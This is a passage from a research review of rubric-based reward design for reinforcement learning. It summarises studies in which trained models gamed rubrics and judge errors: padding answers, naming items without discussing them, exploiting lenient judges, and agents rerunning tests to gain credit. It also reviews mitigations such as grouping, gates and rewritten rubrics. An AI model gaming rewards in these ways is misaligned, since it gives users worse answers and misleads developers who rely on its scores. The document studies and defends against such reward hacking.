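
A single overall score for the unchanged checklist did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave partial credit within each group. The experiment therefore doesn't show that credit must depend on meeting every criterion in a group. None of these three rewards gives separate credit for each criterion.

Other judges also found a loss, but its size varied. A judge from the same family as the training judge found a fall of only 8.2 points. In pairwise comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 94%.

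The effect also varied by subject. On a broader set of appropriateness criteria, training with the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered little, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points.

Using rubrics to choose training examples did not cause this harm. The researchers also trained the model to imitate answers that had scored highest of six on a rubric, and the model's appropriateness rose to 66.3. Its HealthBench coverage was about the same as ProRubric's, but its score on a medical exam fell by 5.7 points.

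### Editing answers before any training

A developer can look for this problem before paying for a training run. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
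| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that lost its most important advice but mentioned one more item could score higher. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the score even more, by 22.7 points, which is consistent with the trained model's long answers.

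Grouping criteria removed most of the reward for naming things, and the failure clauses penalized needless tests. But even under ProRubric, deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 2.2 points. If an answer already fails the group that contains the recommendation, deleting the recommendation doesn't lower the score further.

### Errors by the judge and gaps in the rubric

A policy can also exploit mistakes by the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate this problem from faults in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. If the training judge passes a criterion that the whole panel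 rejects, the training judge probably made a mistake.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly passed and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The strong judge had agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts before training, so even a judge that is accurate on fixed outputs can wrongly pass many criteria during training. These rates include random errors as well as exploitation, and random errors make up a larger share of new passes once real improvement slows. The rewards are firmer evidence of exploitation. With the weak judge in medicine, the training reward kept rising to the end, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell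 to 0.36.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly passed criteria by cause. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion, such as two examples where the criterion required three. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a loose match to the topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both.

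They also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the policy write answers when given the rubric, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, this gap stopped shrinking midway through training, at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

To find gaps in the rubric, the panel compared the trained and untrained models with and without the rubric. In medicine, when the model was trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale without the rubric, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

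The rubrics explain much of this pattern. Criteria that require an answer to contain something held 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content held 8.6%. After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. The link between the rubrics and the pattern is a correlation, and each setup had only one training run.

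### Splitting for the judge, grouping for the score

These two studies seem to give opposite advice. A developer should split compound criteria if judges pass them when an answer meets only part of them, but group easy criteria if a policy collects them separately.

Much of the conflict disappears because judging and scoring are separate steps. The judge could give a verdict on each small criterion, and a program could then give credit for a group only if every verdict in it is positive. Neither study tested this combination. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave its judge whole groups and asked for one verdict on each, which risks the error that Mahmoud and colleagues found. That error may have occurred in the editing test, where partly meeting a criterion earned slightly more reward under ProRubric than under the weighted sum.

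Splitting criteria could address the 36.0% of errors that involved compound criteria, and perhaps another 16.6% in which the main claim was present but a required reason or qualification was missing. It would not fix the remaining errors, in which the judge misread a single requirement.

Strict grouping gives credit for a group only if every criterion in it passes, so an attempt loses the group's whole weight if the judge wrongly rejects one criterion. Groups should therefore be small and contain only criteria that are of little use without one another.

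The studies also disagree about why trained models write worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. An extra experiment in the latter paper supports both explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, almost as much as grouping did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The comparison favors the added criterion, since it covers nearly the same things as the physician criteria used in the test.

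### Making essential criteria a condition

A gate protects an essential criterion more directly, because an attempt that fails it earns nothing for meeting the others. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Their rubrics have about three criteria per question, each marked essential or additional. The reward is the weighted sum, but it drops to 0 if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. In the sales example, a gate on correct totals would leave attempt X at 0.56 and give attempt Y a score of 0.

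Replacing a plain check of the final answer with this reward raised the average score over 15 image benchmarks for all three sets of training questions, from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. These gains can't be credited to the gate alone, because the new reward also added criteria, used programs to check many of them, and stretched small differences between scores.

The gate brings back some of the ties that partial credit is meant to remove. If a policy meets an essential criterion 10% of the time, all eight rollouts fail it and score 0 in 43% of groups. A gate is therefore safest on criteria that the policy already meets fairly often.

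*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a softer rule. It records which criteria depend on which, and reduces a criterion's credit when its prerequisites are unlikely to hold. The paper reports better results with this rule than with a flat sum or a strict gate.

Another option is to attach conditions to each criterion. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a criterion counts only if the relevant part of a research plan follows all seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. The final plan also has a strict length limit, because early runs produced much longer plans. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals. Additive rewards with such limits can therefore produce work that human experts prefer.

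### Rubrics full of specific facts

Broad questions can also lead to rubrics that reward the wrong things. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) classified model-written criteria for ordinary chat requests and found that 66.6% checked for specific facts. For example, the criteria for a web form request named particular fields and functions, although other designs would have worked.

The method rewrites each request as a concrete scenario with a narrower answer before generating the rubric. The share of criteria that checked a specific fact fell to 37.7%, and the share that checked a chain of reasoning rose from 5.9% to 24.6%.

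| Training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | ArenaHard, difficult prompts |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.0 |
| Rubrics for the original requests | 68.6 |
| Rubrics for the rewritten requests | 76.5 |

With the original requests, the training reward rose while the reward on held-out requests fell. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model memorised answer patterns and padded its responses, which grew from 14,000 to 22,000 characters and contained more hedging. With the rewritten requests, responses grew from 3,000 to 5,000 characters. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specific facts, because the requests also changed and many of the rewritten ones included a length limit.

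Narrowing a request carelessly can remove the training signal. When a model narrowed a user's question about safe testosterone levels to the exact figure in a named guideline, all four sampled answers failed all six criteria. A scenario about an athlete's test results led to 13 criteria, 10 of which distinguished between the answers.

In a separate test with a shopping assistant, criteria written for each request raised average helpfulness from 54.8 to 69.7. But the share of duplicate recommendations rose from 2.8% to 13.2%, and the share of invented product identifiers from 11.3% to 29.5%. Adding five general criteria aimed at such faults cut these shares to 1.6% and 7.7% and lowered helpfulness by less than one point. A few criteria that apply to every task can therefore reduce faults that many task-specific criteria miss.

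### From single answers to large agent rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues trained their models mainly to write answers, not to carry out long agent tasks. The same is true of the experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. If the grader runs the script, an agent can't earn credit for a working script just by mentioning one, but it has other easy ways to collect credit. *T1* (2026), which trains agents on command-line tasks, warns that rewarding the number of tests passed can lead an agent to prolong its work simply to pass more of them.

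In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), an agent can run the same test command several times to satisfy a criterion for repeated attempts to fix a problem. The paper counters this with programs that detect such behavior and score each step 0 or −1. A positive reward for every clean step would encourage the agent to take more steps, and using only penalties avoids this.

In a grading tree like PaperBench's, points from easy criteria can make up for failures on hard ones, because the tree's weighted averages are equivalent to a flat weighted sum. Each branch's weight limits how much a policy can earn from the easy leaves in that branch, however many there are. But a policy could still earn a large part of the grade by writing code for many experiments and getting none of them to work. No published experiment shows whether training on PaperBench would lead a policy to do this.

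Dividing such a tree into two to five groups, as ProRubric does, would make each group far too large. An average PaperBench rubric split into four groups would have 104 leaves in each. A policy that met each leaf 90% of the time, independently, would complete a given group about once in 57,000 attempts. Grouping at the bottom of the tree is more practical, because a group of four leaves would pass 66% of the time at the same rate. Even there, grouping makes sense only for leaves that depend on one another, such as the parts of one algorithm, and not for separate experiments.

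Gates also suit large trees. PaperBench already has one, which gives a submission no credit for execution or results if it lacks a reproduction script. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, similarly gives an agent a penalty score for a whole rubric dimension if it breaks a non-negotiable criterion in that dimension.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades all rollouts of a task on the same random subset of criteria and changes the subset at every step, so that a fixed template earns a high reward less reliably. This would also reduce the amount of grading on a rubric with hundreds of leaves. A policy can still make up for failing some criteria in the subset by meeting others.

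Developers can test a large rubric for undeserved credit by removing the evidence that a leaf requires and grading the work again, as *MetaRubric* (2026) does for written responses. During training, they also need a different kind of quality measure from the one used as the reward. Holding back a random tenth of the leaves would probably not be enough. In the medical experiment, the model's score rose even on HealthBench criteria that it had never trained on, because those criteria rewarded the same broad coverage. The decline appeared only on criteria for whether the answer suited the patient, and in comparisons made without a rubric.
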